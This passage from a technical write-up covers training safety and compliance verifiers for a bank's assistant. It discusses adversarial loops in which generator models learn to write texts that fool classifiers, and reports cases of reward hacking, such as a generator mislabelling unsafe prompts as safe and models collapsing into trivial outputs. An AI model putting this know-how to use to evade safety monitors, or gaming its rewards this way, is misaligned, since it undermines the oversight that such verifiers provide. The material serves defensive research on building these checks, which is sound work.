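A third option is to leave the text alone and change the rule. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that takes extra rules as input, and a process in which a language model writes rules that either preserve or reverse the original verdict on a user's prompt. The bank could pair "The fund has averaged 8% a year" with its current rule, which allows the sentence, and with a stricter rule against quoting past performance. This works only for verifiers that take the policy as input, as DynaGuard does. A verifier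 trained for one fixed rule would get contradictory labels for the same sentence.

Whichever method the builder uses, both halves of a pair should go into the same part of the data, training or testing. Otherwise, the verifier might do well on a test case because it recognises the topic from training. *HaloGuard 1.0* extends the rule to every translation and reformatted copy of a pair.

### Prompts alone or prompts with responses

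Many published classifiers, including HaloGuard, DuoGuard and AdaGuard, read only the user's prompt. Their training data takes less work to produce because nobody has to generate responses, and they can block a request before the assistant starts writing. But the customer's question about her deposit is acceptable and can receive either a compliant or a violating answer, and prompt-only data can't teach a verifier to tell those answers apart.

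Each example also needs its prompt, because the same response can break the policy after one prompt and comply after another. Suppose another customer already has £13,000 in an ordinary savings account and asks whether he should leave it there. In reply to him, "Leave the money in for five years, and you'll have your deposit" doesn't promise a gain. The builder should include some pairs with the same response to different prompts, or the verifier may learn to ignore the prompt.

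Some rules depend on much more than the last message. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao et al., 2026) tests models that judge customer-service dialogues averaging 16.6 turns. Some of its rules apply throughout, some only at a particular step of a procedure, and some only after a trigger, such as a request for a human agent. If the assistant keeps chatting after that request, its reply may look harmless to a verifier that isn't given the request. *CompliBench* labels each assistant turn separately. A verifier that blocks responses before they are sent needs labels like these, because a single label for the whole dialogue doesn't identify which reply to block.

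*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) offers some evidence from a working product by comparing four defences against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The oldest used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, and the later ones used a classifier for the whole exchange. The most robust was one of the later systems, but it also had other improvements, so the exchange classifier may not fully explain its robustness.

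### Where the first examples come from

Logs show how customers and the assistant write, though privacy rules may limit their use. People can invent violations that haven't happened yet. A sensible division is to take the style from logs and the kinds of violation from people. *HaloGuard 1.0* has its generator imitate the length and tone of existing prompts, some from real users, because generated prompts otherwise look too clean. For DynaGuard's training data, Hoover and colleagues gave the generator hand-written traits for the user and the assistant, and a short hand-written account of how the assistant breaks or keeps the policy. They produced 40,000 policies by combining and rewording rules from a curated bank.

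A generator may refuse to write violations. This is unlikely to be a problem for the bank, but with a policy on weapons it could leave the most serious parts of the coverage table empty. Worse, the refusal may enter the dataset labeled "violating". HaloGuard's builders found a refusal in Swahili that had passed an English keyword filter. They now compare the meaning of each translated text with that of 16 standard refusals and discard close matches. An output verifier's builder should apply this filter only to texts with the claimed label "violating", because a correct reply such as "I can't promise you a return" can resemble a refusal, and the verifier needs such replies as counterparts to the violations.

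The builder also has to choose between sampling responses from the deployed assistant and writing violations from scratch. Sampled responses are worded like the ones the verifier will check in use, but few of them are violations. Violations written from scratch can fill any cell of the table, but they will have the generator's style.

Yang and colleagues combine the two. They alter one of the assistant's guidelines and let it follow the altered version in a simulated conversation, so it breaks the real guideline while following its instructions. The bank could do this with a test copy of its own assistant. That would preserve the assistant's style and might avoid some refusals, since nobody asks the model to break a rule. Following the altered guideline must break the original. If the rule is to offer at most three options, for example, an instruction to offer two produces no violation.

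They also search for violations that are hard to detect. One model checks that the altered guideline has changed the assistant's behaviour, and a second model judges the reply against the original guideline. If the second model misses the violation, the search keeps the alteration. Otherwise, it revises the alteration, for up to three rounds. This selects for the second model's mistakes, so the search needs a reliable check that the reply does violate the original guideline.

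Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,400 examples from airline conversations, with reasoning written by GPT-5. On new airline conversations, it caught 89% of violating turns, compared with 28% before training and 81% for GPT-5. It did nearly as well in healthcare and insurance, which it hadn't been trained on. These figures don't separate the effect of the search from that of ordinary training. The search also doesn't train the generator on its successes or the judge on its mistakes.

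## Training the generator and the verifier in turns

*CompliBench* searches for replies that a fixed judge gets wrong. In adversarial training, the builder instead trains the generator and the verifier in turns for several rounds.

Deng, Yang and colleagues trained the DuoGuard classifier this way, as they describe in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*. They first released the paper in February 2025 under a different title, and the AISTATS conference published it in 2026. The classifier can read either a user's message or an assistant's response, but the generator writes only user messages. To train an output verifier, a builder would instead keep the user's message fixed and have the generator rewrite the response.

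### One round of DuoGuard

Deng and colleagues began with about 2.06 million labelled texts from public datasets, 81% of them in English. Their generator was an "uncensored" 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which they chose because it would write harmful queries in several languages. They built the classifier from Qwen2.5, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, by replacing its last layer with one that scores 12 kinds of harm.

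The classifier first trains on the seed examples alone. Each round then has six steps.

1. The generator takes a seed example and writes eight new messages inspired by it, in a chosen language. Each candidate inherits the label of its seed.
2. The generator rates the candidates for harm, from 1 (absolutely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). This rating acts as a filter, because a low score suggests that a supposedly unsafe message isn't unsafe. Other filters remove refusals and texts of unsuitable length.
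3. The classifier judges each remaining candidate, and a program compares its verdict with the inherited label.
4. The candidates that the classifier got wrong join the training data. Those it got right do not.
5. The classifier trains again from scratch on the enlarged dataset. Deng and colleagues start afresh each time to keep the training stable.
6. The generator trains with DPO on pairs of candidates from the same seed. In each pair, the preferred text fooled the classifier and the rejected text didn't.

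A text can fool the classifier because it is subtle, but also because it is garbled or mislabelled. DuoGuard therefore needs more than the classifier's prediction to choose its pairs, and its first version sorted candidates into four preference levels. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out four such levels in *CHILLGuard* for a Chinese classifier modelled on DuoGuard. Their generator scores each text's quality, again from 1 to 5.

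| Level | Classifier's verdict | Quality score | Role in a DPO pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 3 or more | Preferred |
| 2 | Wrong | Below 3 | Preferred, but only over level 4 |
| 3 | Right | Below 3 | Rejected, if no level 4 text is available |
| 4 | Right | 3 or more | Rejected |

The best pair is level 1 with level 4. Both texts are well written, so the main difference between them is whether they fooled the classifier. Yu, Wang and colleagues never pair level 2 with level 3, because both texts are poor and the comparison would be mostly noise.

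For the bank, the seed might be "You'll earn a guaranteed 8% a year", in reply to the customer who needs a deposit. Suppose the verifier flags one candidate, "You're certain to make 8%", but misses another, "Leave the money in for five years, though, and you'll have your deposit". The second goes into the verifier's training data, and DPO makes the generator more likely to write texts like it.

A third candidate might be "You may have your deposit in five years, or less than you put in". The verifier correctly passes it, but the text has inherited the label "violating", so the program counts the pass as a mistake. Only the generator's own rating can keep this text out of the training data. That is a weak safeguard, since Mazza and Levi got almost chance accuracy when a single model reviewed its own examples.

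### How well DuoGuard performed

Deng and colleagues compared DuoGuard with LlamaGuard3, a family of safety classifiers from Meta. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on six English benchmarks. The last column shows whether DuoGuard's listed seed sources include the benchmark's training set.

| Benchmark | DuoGuard (0.5B) | LlamaGuard3 (8B) | Training set among the seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | No |
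| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | No |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | Yes |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | Yes |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | No |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | No |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 | |

An average lead of 11.5 points is impressive for a model one-sixteenth the size, but it depends heavily on three benchmarks. DuoGuard's seed data included the training sets of ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Deng and colleagues removed any overlap with the test data, so the classifier hadn't seen the test examples, but it had learned from texts with the same origin and labelling conventions.

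The third is RTP-LX, where DuoGuard leads by 43 points. DuoGuard's seeds include several collections of toxic comments, so its definition of harm may simply be closer to RTP-LX's than LlamaGuard3's is. On the other three benchmarks, LlamaGuard3 averages 69.3 and DuoGuard 67.2. One of these is XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. That loss matters to a bank because its verifier has to pass many harmless answers that mention guarantees.

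DuoGuard took 16.5 milliseconds per input, compared with 58.9 for LlamaGuard3. It was therefore about 3.6 times as fast, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 4.5.

None of these comparisons shows how much the adversarial loop contributed, but an ablation in the first version of the paper comes closer. Average F1 was 63.3 after training on the seeds alone, 64.1 after adding all the generated data, and 70.8 after adding only the selected data. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from selection, which is good evidence for step 4. But selection removes both easy texts and texts with suspect labels, and the ablation doesn't separate the two effects. It also doesn't test whether an untrained generator would have done as well with the same selection.

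Part of the gain came from languages that the seeds covered poorly. English made up 81% of the seeds but only 13% of the texts generated in the first round. Scores in French, Spanish and German rose substantially after that round, and the gap with English had narrowed by the second round. A bank that works only in English might gain less because it has no such gap to close.

The generated data did prove useful for training models other than the one used to select it. Deng and colleagues trained two larger classifiers on data chosen with the 0.5B model, and both had slightly higher English averages, 75.7 and 76.2. A builder could therefore run the loop with a small verifier and then train a larger one on the resulting data.

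The AISTATS version has the same benchmark scores. In its abstract, Deng and colleagues focus on the minimax game and stress the shortage of safe but sensitive texts, which they say causes false alarms. The XSTest result suggests that DuoGuard hasn't solved that problem.

### The same loop in CHILLGuard

The basic idea predates both systems. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, a paper from August 2023, one model learns to write problematic prompts and a second, called the judge, learns to detect them. The prompts from each round then serve as training data. DuoGuard adds DPO for the generator and a multilingual dataset.

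Yu, Wang and colleagues started from 405,007 Chinese texts in 31 categories of harm and ran their loop for three iterations. In iteration 0, the classifier trains on the starting data. In iteration 1, an untrained generator rewrites each seed prompt four times, and a new classifier trains on the starting data plus all the rewrites. In iteration 2, the classifier from iteration 1 judges those rewrites, and the generator trains for the only time, on its successes and failures. The generator then produces a new set of rewrites, and the final classifier trains on the starting data plus the new set.

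They also developed a variant of DPO, called model-aware DPO, to concentrate training on the difficult pairs. It raises β, the weight of the KL penalty, for batches where the generator already clearly favours the preferred texts, and lowers it for batches where it doesn't.

Unlike the DuoGuard ablation, theirs includes an untrained generator. The table gives F1 on their own test set for three sizes of classifier.

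| Training data | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 63.80 | 79.89 | 78.87 |
| With rewrites by the untrained generator | 77.43 | 85.46 | 84.42 |
| With rewrites after standard DPO | 72.57 | 88.45 | 88.85 |
| With rewrites after model-aware DPO | 82.72 | 89.43 | 89.77 |

At every classifier size, the untrained generator accounted for more than half of the total gain. Training it with model-aware DPO added four to five points. Standard DPO added three to four points for the larger classifiers, but for the smallest one it did worse than the untrained generator. A builder should therefore try the untrained generator first and use its result as the baseline.

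The same pipeline produced the starting data and the test set, and it also rewrites prompts to hide their harmfulness. Training on rewritten prompts may therefore help more on this test than it would elsewhere. On public datasets of responses, which are closer to what an output verifier checks, the 8B model averaged 79.16, below LlamaGuard3's 83.27. The two smaller models also scored below the best competitor in their size group on responses. These results don't support the paper's claim that CHILLGuard consistently outperforms all alternatives on both prompts and responses.

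CHILLGuard's way of finding hard examples has a weakness that DuoGuard's avoids. DuoGuard tests its classifier on new candidates before training on them. In CHILLGuard, the classifier that judges the first rewrites has already trained on them and their labels. If its prediction still differs from a label, the text may be very subtle, but the label may also be wrong. Yu, Wang and colleagues used a vote among four language models to correct labels in the starting data, but they don't describe such a vote for the rewrites made inside the loop.

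### Mode collapse

Once a generator has found a text that fools the verifier, it gains most by writing that text again. Deng and colleagues derive what an ideal generator would do against a fixed verifier. It would write each text x with a probability proportional to

$$p_0(x \mid y)\; p(y \mid x)^{-1/\beta}$$

where p_0 is its starting probability for the text and p(y | x) is the verifier's probability for the claimed label.

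Suppose the bank's generator is equally likely to write two subtle violations, and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 of being violations. With β at 1, the ideal generator would write the second text twice as often as the first. With β at 0.01, DuoGuard's setting, it would write the second 2^100 times as often, so it would practically never write the first. DuoGuard's generator stays far from this extreme because it makes only one pass through its pairs, at a low learning rate, but longer training would move it closer.

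Damani and colleagues saw this kind of narrowing in a story-writing model that they rewarded when a language model judged its stories better than human ones. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones. They also tried KL penalties with β set to 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The strongest penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones but reduced the gain in quality. Adding a source discriminator to the reward preserved much more variety.

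Seed examples give some protection, because the generator has to start from a different text each time. But it could still add the same trick to every seed, such as ending each answer with "and you'll have your deposit". After each round, the builder can use the coverage table to limit how many texts from any one cell go into training.

### Cycling and forgetting

Two models can also chase each other in circles. Suppose the bank's generator can make its promises in prose or in tables of projected balances. Let b measure how strongly it favours tables, and let a measure how much weaker the verifier is on tables than on prose. Negative values mean the reverse. The generator gains from writing whatever the verifier is weak on, so its gain is ab, and the verifier tries to reduce ab. If they take turns to adjust by a step of size η, each round is

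$$a \leftarrow a - \eta b, \qquad \text{then} \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta a$$

The equilibrium is a = b = 0, where the verifier is equally good at both forms and the generator gains nothing by favouring either. But if the verifier starts weak on tables, with a = 1, b = 0 and η = 0.1, the two models never reach it. The generator moves towards tables, and the verifier improves on tables until it is weaker on prose, so the generator then moves to prose. After about 63 rounds, both models are back close to where they began.

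Penalising the generator for moving away from its initial behaviour damps this cycle. If the generator's gain becomes ab − (β/2)b², its update is b ← b + η(a − βb). With β at 0.5, a and b spiral towards zero, getting about 2.5% closer each round. The KL penalty has a similar effect in real training.

Forgetting makes cycling worse. A verifier trained mainly on recent violations in tables may stop catching earlier ones in prose, which the generator can then use again. DuoGuard prevents this by keeping every misclassified candidate and retraining on the whole collection. CHILLGuard keeps its starting data but drops the first set of rewrites before training the final classifier, so any violations that appeared only in that set are missing from the final training data.

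Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute when the models take turns every few seconds instead of every few days. Damani and colleagues update their discriminator continuously, so they use a replay buffer, a store of earlier examples. Half of each batch of generated texts comes from the most recent outputs, and the other half from a roughly uniform random sample of all outputs so far. Their discriminator separates human texts from a model's, but the same buffer would work for a compliance verifier. The bank would also need to mix in real labelled responses, because the buffer holds only generated ones.

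Some cycling is harmless. In the number puzzle with a flawed check, cheating rose around step 30 but soon fell back almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work, which removed the reward for it.

In other cases, the generator and discriminator keep reacting to each other over an irrelevant feature. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Training became steadier when the discriminator read a summary of the plot, style and tone instead. A summary might leave out the words that make a promise, so a bank can't use quite the same remedy. It can, however, track the length of the generated responses and compare violating examples with compliant ones of similar length.

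### One model outrunning the other

DuoGuard needs at least one success and one failure among the eight candidates from a seed, or it can't form a DPO pair. If the verifier gets each candidate wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of a usable set is

$$1 - (1-e)^8 - e^8$$

When the verifier has a 5% error rate, 34% of seeds yield a pair. The share falls to 7.7% at a 1% error rate and 0.8% at 0.1%, so the generator has fewer pairs to learn from as the verifier improves. Pairs are also scarce if the verifier is nearly always wrong. Writing more candidates for each seed helps. Ranking candidates by the verifier's probability instead of its verdict also helps, because eight texts that all failed will usually have failed by different margins.

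Damani and colleagues use two measures to keep the generator and discriminator evenly matched. They train the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, since an untrained one would give the generator meaningless rewards. After that, they update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the generator's latest batch falls below 80%.

The warm-up suits a verifier equally well, and DuoGuard already provides it by training on the seed examples. The accuracy threshold suits a verifier less well because it holds the discriminator back. Damani and colleagues lose little by this because they want a good generator, but a bank wants the best possible verifier. The bank could keep two copies of the verifier, holding back the one that sets the generator's reward and letting the one it plans to deploy keep learning. These papers don't test that option.

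The reward −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives the claimed label, has no upper limit. It is 0.69 when p is 0.5 but 9.2 when p is 0.0001, so a few extreme texts can dominate an update. Damani and colleagues compared several ways of turning a discriminator's score into a reward, and chose the plain probability because it stays between 0 and 1. The equivalent for a verifier is 1 − p, which ranks texts in the same order as −log p but never exceeds 1.

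Large rewards are a realistic concern. Using French datasets, Deng and colleagues found that the classifier trained only on seeds was often very confident when it was wrong. The builder wants the generator to find some of those errors. But an example with a false claimed label also looks like a confident error, so an unlimited reward gives such examples the most influence over training.

A different failure occurs when both models do well by making the task trivial. The *V1* paper (March 2026), which trains one model both to write solutions and to judge them, describes a collapse into empty solutions. An empty solution is wrong but very easy to judge, so a model rewarded for accurate judgements can benefit from writing one. In the bank's case, the generator would always write "guaranteed 8%" and the verifier would always catch it. The verifier's accuracy would be high, but neither model would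 learn anything. A builder can guard against this by rejecting empty or repeated texts before training, and by giving no reward for texts that the verifier already judges reliably.

Damani and colleagues say that their measures reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it. Juneja and colleagues' system for checking reasoning steps needed an optimiser designed for games, which is further evidence that ordinary training can be unreliable here. Builders should save a copy of the verifier after every round, because the latest may not be the best, and compare the copies on real labelled responses that neither model has trained on.

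### What the convergence proofs cover

Deng and colleagues prove that DuoGuard's training converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither model can gain by changing alone. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments* (2024) makes a similar claim for a game between a model that writes attack prompts and an assistant that learns to answer them better. Such results fall well short of guaranteeing that the loop will settle down.

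The existence proof relies on the objective being concave in the generator's probabilities and convex in the verifier's. The toy game with a and b has the same property and also has an equilibrium, but its players circle that equilibrium forever. So knowing that an equilibrium exists is little help in predicting whether training will reach it.

The convergence proof is stronger. It shows that, under certain conditions, two rounds of best responses always bring the models closer to the equilibrium. The main condition is

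$$\frac{4\,\gamma^{-1/\beta}}{\alpha\,\beta\,\gamma\,\delta} < 1$$

Here γ is the lowest probability that the verifier may give to either label, and α is the lowest overall probability of any text that the generator could write. δ is the lowest possible value of the constant that scales the generator's ideal probabilities so that they add up to 1. Deng and colleagues note that the condition holds if β is large enough.

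β has to be greater than 8M, where M is the number of different texts the generator could write. There are two labels, so γ can't exceed 1/2. The scaling constant δ is an average of terms that are each at most γ^(−1/β), so δ can't exceed that either. The least likely of the M texts has a probability of at most 1/M, so α can't exceed 1/M. Together, these limits make the left-hand side at least 8M/β, which gives the bound on β.

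Even a generator that could write only two texts would need a β above 16 to meet the theorem's condition, and DuoGuard used 0.01. At a β of 16, the ideal generator in the earlier example would write the harder violation only about 4% more often than the easier one. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only when the generator barely responds to the verifier, which defeats the purpose of training it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so DuoGuard's training may well converge without meeting it.

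The theorem also describes a simpler procedure than the one Deng and colleagues ran. In the proof, each model is a list of probabilities that can be set freely, and each turn finds the perfect response to the other model. A real verifier is a network whose weights affect its scores for every text. If training raises its score for "you'll have your deposit", its score for "you may have your deposit" will probably rise as well. The objective isn't generally convex in those weights, and a short run of training doesn't find a perfect response. Deng and colleagues' classifier also trains on the seeds and all the texts misclassified so far, while the classifier in the proof trains on everything the current generator writes.

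Finally, the models can converge even if the inherited labels are false. For a given text, the ideal verifier assigns each label a probability equal to how often the text comes with that label. Suppose the bank's generator produces "The fund has averaged 8% a year, but you could lose money" under both labels, and the label is "violating" three times in four. The ideal verifier then gives this compliant answer a 75% probability of being a violation. The loop could therefore converge as the theorem describes and still produce a verifier that blocks good answers.

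## Checking that an invented violation is a violation

False labels do more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training because the loop keeps the texts that the verifier gets wrong, and a mislabelled text looks the same as one of the verifier's mistakes.

### How selection concentrates false labels

Suppose the bank's generator writes 1,000 texts labeled as violations, and 50 of them are actually compliant. Many builders would accept a false-label rate of 5%. If the verifier judges 90% of texts correctly, it passes 45 of the 50 compliant texts and wrongly passes 95 of the 950 true violations. All 140 of these verdicts differ from the labels, so the loop selects the texts as hard examples. Of these, 45 have false labels, or 32%.

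A more accurate verifier makes the problem worse.

| Verifier's accuracy | True violations selected | Compliant texts selected | Mislabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

If ε is the generator's false-label rate and a is the verifier's accuracy, the mislabelled share is

$$\frac{\varepsilon a}{\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)(1-a)}$$

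Selection therefore multiplies the odds of a false label by a/(1 − a), where a is the verifier's accuracy. This factor is 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99%. To keep false labels to a tenth of the selected texts, the generator can mislabel at most one text in 82 when the verifier is 90% accurate, and one in 892 when it is 99% accurate.

These figures assume that the verifier is equally accurate on violations and compliant texts, but a good generator makes it less accurate on violations. If the verifier misses half of the true violations and still correctly passes 99% of compliant texts, the loop selects 475 true violations and about 50 false ones, so only 9% are mislabelled. The risk of mislabelling is greatest once the generator stops finding real weaknesses, because the loop then has little to select except mislabelled texts.

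The same thing happens when people try to fool a model. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write sentences that a model would misjudge. Each worker was given a passage and a target label, which specified whether the sentence should follow from the passage, contradict it or do neither. Whenever the model predicted a different label, two other people checked the example, and a third broke ties. The researchers then trained a stronger model and repeated the exercise. The table gives the results for Wikipedia passages.

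| Round | Model disagreed with the writer | Checkers confirmed the model's error | Unconfirmed share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 6.9% | 53% |

By the third round, more than half of the writers' apparent successes were unconfirmed. Some of those labels may have been right, and raising the writers' limit from five attempts to ten after the first round might have affected quality. Even so, the trend is the one expected from the arithmetic.

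A crude filter is to discard the examples with the highest loss, since many of them will be mislabelled. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (2021) reports an experiment in which 10% of the labels in three image datasets were randomly corrupted. The highest-loss images were overwhelmingly the mislabelled ones, and a model trained on those images did much worse than one trained on a random selection.

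But difficult examples with correct labels can also have a high loss. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) describes datasets with controlled amounts of difficulty and label noise. Increasing difficulty moved loss and confidence in the same directions as increasing noise, so a filter that uses either measure also removes correct hard examples. In the bank's case, the verifier disputes a claimed label when it gives that label a probability below 1/2, so every text it disputes has a higher loss than every text it accepts. Dropping the 20% of the 1,000 texts with the highest loss would remove all 140 disputed texts, including the 95 real violations the verifier had missed.

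A second model can help to separate the two groups by acting as a check on the labels. The conference version of the image study, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (2022), uses a selection rule that takes the loss of the model being trained and subtracts the loss of another model, trained on separate data. If both models assign a label low probability, the difference is small and the rule tends to skip the example. With 10% of labels corrupted, the rule gave the mislabelled examples low priority.

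### Apple's experiment without a label check

In July 2025, Ilin and colleagues at Apple ran an adversarial loop with no label check in the generator's reward, and the classifier got worse. The classifier had 300 million parameters and read only users' prompts, even when a dataset included responses. They asked the generator, an "uncensored" model called Dolphin with about 7 billion parameters, for either a safe or an unsafe prompt, and the request set the prompt's claimed label.

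The researchers first fine-tuned the classifier on a cleaned mixture of three public datasets, then ranked the training examples by loss. They dropped the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors and kept the remaining examples with above-average loss, which they called "hard but learnable". The generator learned to imitate these and wrote 10,000 new examples, which the researchers used to train the classifier further.

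The adversarial stage used GRPO, with the classifier's loss on the claimed label as the reward and a KL penalty weight of 0.01. The generator wrote another 10,000 examples, the classifier trained on them, and the researchers repeated the stage. The table shows the classifier's scores on the ToxicChat test set.

| Stage | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the generator's examples | 0.686 | 0.737 |
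| After ordinary fine-tuning of the generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| After one adversarial stage | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After two adversarial stages | 0.470 | 0.694 |

F1 fell sharply before the adversarial training began, while AUPR rose. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are violations) with recall (the share of violations that the classifier flags) at a single threshold. AUPR covers all thresholds, so it depends only on how well the classifier ranks violations above compliant texts. F1 can therefore fall even as the ranking improves.

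| Text | True label | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Violating | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | Compliant | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C | Violating | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| D | Compliant | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| E | Compliant | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| F | Compliant | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.5, training adds a false alarm on text D, and F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.67. But both violations now rank above all the compliant texts, so AUPR rises from 0.83 to 1. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would bring F1 to 1 as well.

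Something similar probably happened at Apple during ordinary fine-tuning. F1 rose on the other three benchmarks at that stage, which suggests the classifier had improved but needed a new threshold for ToxicChat. Ilin and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, so it isn't clear whether the lower F1 on ToxicChat came from false alarms or missed violations. A builder should choose the threshold again after each round, using real labelled responses.

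A new threshold wouldn't repair the damage from the adversarial stages, because AUPR, which is measured across all thresholds, fell in both. The first fall was only 0.007, which may be noise. The second was a further 0.082, and it left AUPR lower than before training on any of the generator's examples.

The researchers read the generated texts and concluded that the generator was exploiting the reward by writing unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. One supposedly safe prompt is a question about how to manipulate people into thinking that something is happening. However, some of the other published examples, such as a request for a research paper on green energy, look harmless, and the researchers do not say how many labels were false. Their explanation fits the incentive well, but false labels may not account for the whole decline.

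A run that made the generator's reward depend on a label check would have helped to settle the question. The researchers didn't do this, though they had a suitable check. When cleaning other data, they asked several language models to judge each text and took a majority vote.

The generator could fail more completely when Ilin and colleagues trained it with PPO or REINFORCE, an older policy gradient method. Both led to rapid collapse when the rewards lacked variety, producing output such as a long row of stars, the word "and" repeated among stray quotation marks, and near-identical code comments. They describe these methods as less constrained than GRPO. They also recommend training the classifier for at least three epochs before adversarial training begins, since the generator can otherwise exploit it with trivial examples.

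### APRM's rule-based check

The collapse doesn't rule out PPO for adversarial training. Juneja and colleagues used it in APRM, a system for checking steps of mathematical reasoning, published in November 2025. They added a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator for varied output. They also checked every label before rewarding the generator.

APRM's generator takes a correct step from a solution and tries to turn it into a plausible error. The verifier then judges the new step, and the payoffs depend on whether the step is really wrong.

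| Altered step | Verifier's verdict | Generator's payoff | Verifier's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Apple's reward would be high in the third row, where the generator's claimed error isn't real and the verifier correctly finds none. APRM penalizes the generator in that case, and its rewards also discourage risky edits. If a type of edit fools the verifier half the time when it produces a real error, the generator's average reward is positive only if more than two-thirds of edits of that type produce real errors. For a written policy, a similar reward might steer the generator away from the cases closest to the boundary, where its labels are least certain.

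A program checks whether the altered step is wrong by comparing it with the original. The two must first be similar but not identical. For example, the altered step must be between half and twice as long as the original, and the edits must be small. The program then compares the two mathematically by simplifying the difference between their expressions and evaluating them at test values. Other rules check for illegal operations such as division by zero, for inconsistent units, and for variables whose meaning has changed.

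This comparison takes little enough compute to run on every text the generator writes. But a step can differ from the original and still be true. If the original gives the chance of rolling an odd number as 1/3, a rewrite that correctly gives the chance of an even number as 2/3 has a different value, and the comparison could wrongly confirm it as an error.

One problem shows how the generator's errors became subtler. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll is a 2.

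- After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd and even faces, which is easy to spot.
- After 1,000, it misread the rule and doubled every number on the die after an odd roll.
- After 3,000, it correctly found that the chance of a 2 was 2/6 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one. It then took the plain average, 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely, so the correct answer is 2/9.

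The researchers chose this one example, so it doesn't show how typical the progression was. But the last error is the kind a builder wants, because the calculations are correct and only one inference is faulty.

### Stabilising the contest

APRM's two models take turns, with five updates each. Half of the verifier's examples are correct steps from MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and half are errors from current and past versions of the generator, which helps to prevent forgetting. The optimiser, optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA), is meant to prevent the circling described in the previous section. Its update is

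$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\bigl(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\bigr)$$

z contains the parameters of both models, η is the step size, and F is the combined gradient that an ordinary update follows. OGDA adds the latest change in the gradient, F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1}), as a prediction of the next change. In the toy game between promises in prose and promises in tables, OGDA with the same step size of 0.1 brings the models about 0.5% closer to the equilibrium each round.

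Juneja and colleagues prove that OGDA converges if the game is strongly monotone. Roughly, this means the updates always bring any two states of the game closer together. The weights of real neural networks may not satisfy that condition, so experiments are more informative than the proof. The researchers removed OGDA and the entropy bonus in turn, and measured how well a separate language model, the solver, answered problems with the verifier's guidance.

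| Version of APRM | Solver's reported average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full | 85.2 |
| Without the entropy bonus | 80.9 |
| Without OGDA | 79.2 |
| Without either | 78.4 |

Averaging the individual benchmark scores gives results about half a point lower, but the gaps between versions remain and are evidence that stable training matters. However, no version removes the label check or uses an untrained generator, so the experiment doesn't show how much the check or the adversarial training contributed.

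APRM's verifier still missed one recurring kind of error, the use of a theorem whose conditions don't hold. In one case, a solver applied Jensen's inequality to a function that is concave over only part of the relevant range, and the verifier accepted the proof. The researchers suggest that their generator, an 8-billion-parameter model, was too small to invent such errors. The label check may also be partly responsible. In the Jensen example, the invalid argument reaches a true conclusion, so a check that compares formulas and numbers might find nothing wrong. The generator would then lose a point for writing an error that the verifier needed to learn to detect.

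### Recomputing the reported gains

The APRM paper's scores don't support its headline figure, an average gain in solver accuracy of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest trained verifier in the comparison. The paper reports results on five benchmarks for each of four solvers, and several of the averages don't match the scores beside them.

| Solver | ReST-MCTS, reported | ReST-MCTS, recomputed | APRM, reported | APRM, recomputed | Recomputed gain |
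|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 80.3 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.6 | 79.9 | 85.2 | 81.8 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 52.9 | 1.8 |

The recomputed gains average 2.3 points and the reported averages would give 4.6, so neither matches the claimed 3.4. On JEEBench, whose questions are unlike the training data, the recomputed gain is 3.1 points, compared with the claimed 5.3. On MATH500, which is close to the training data, APRM was slightly worse than ReST-MCTS on average.

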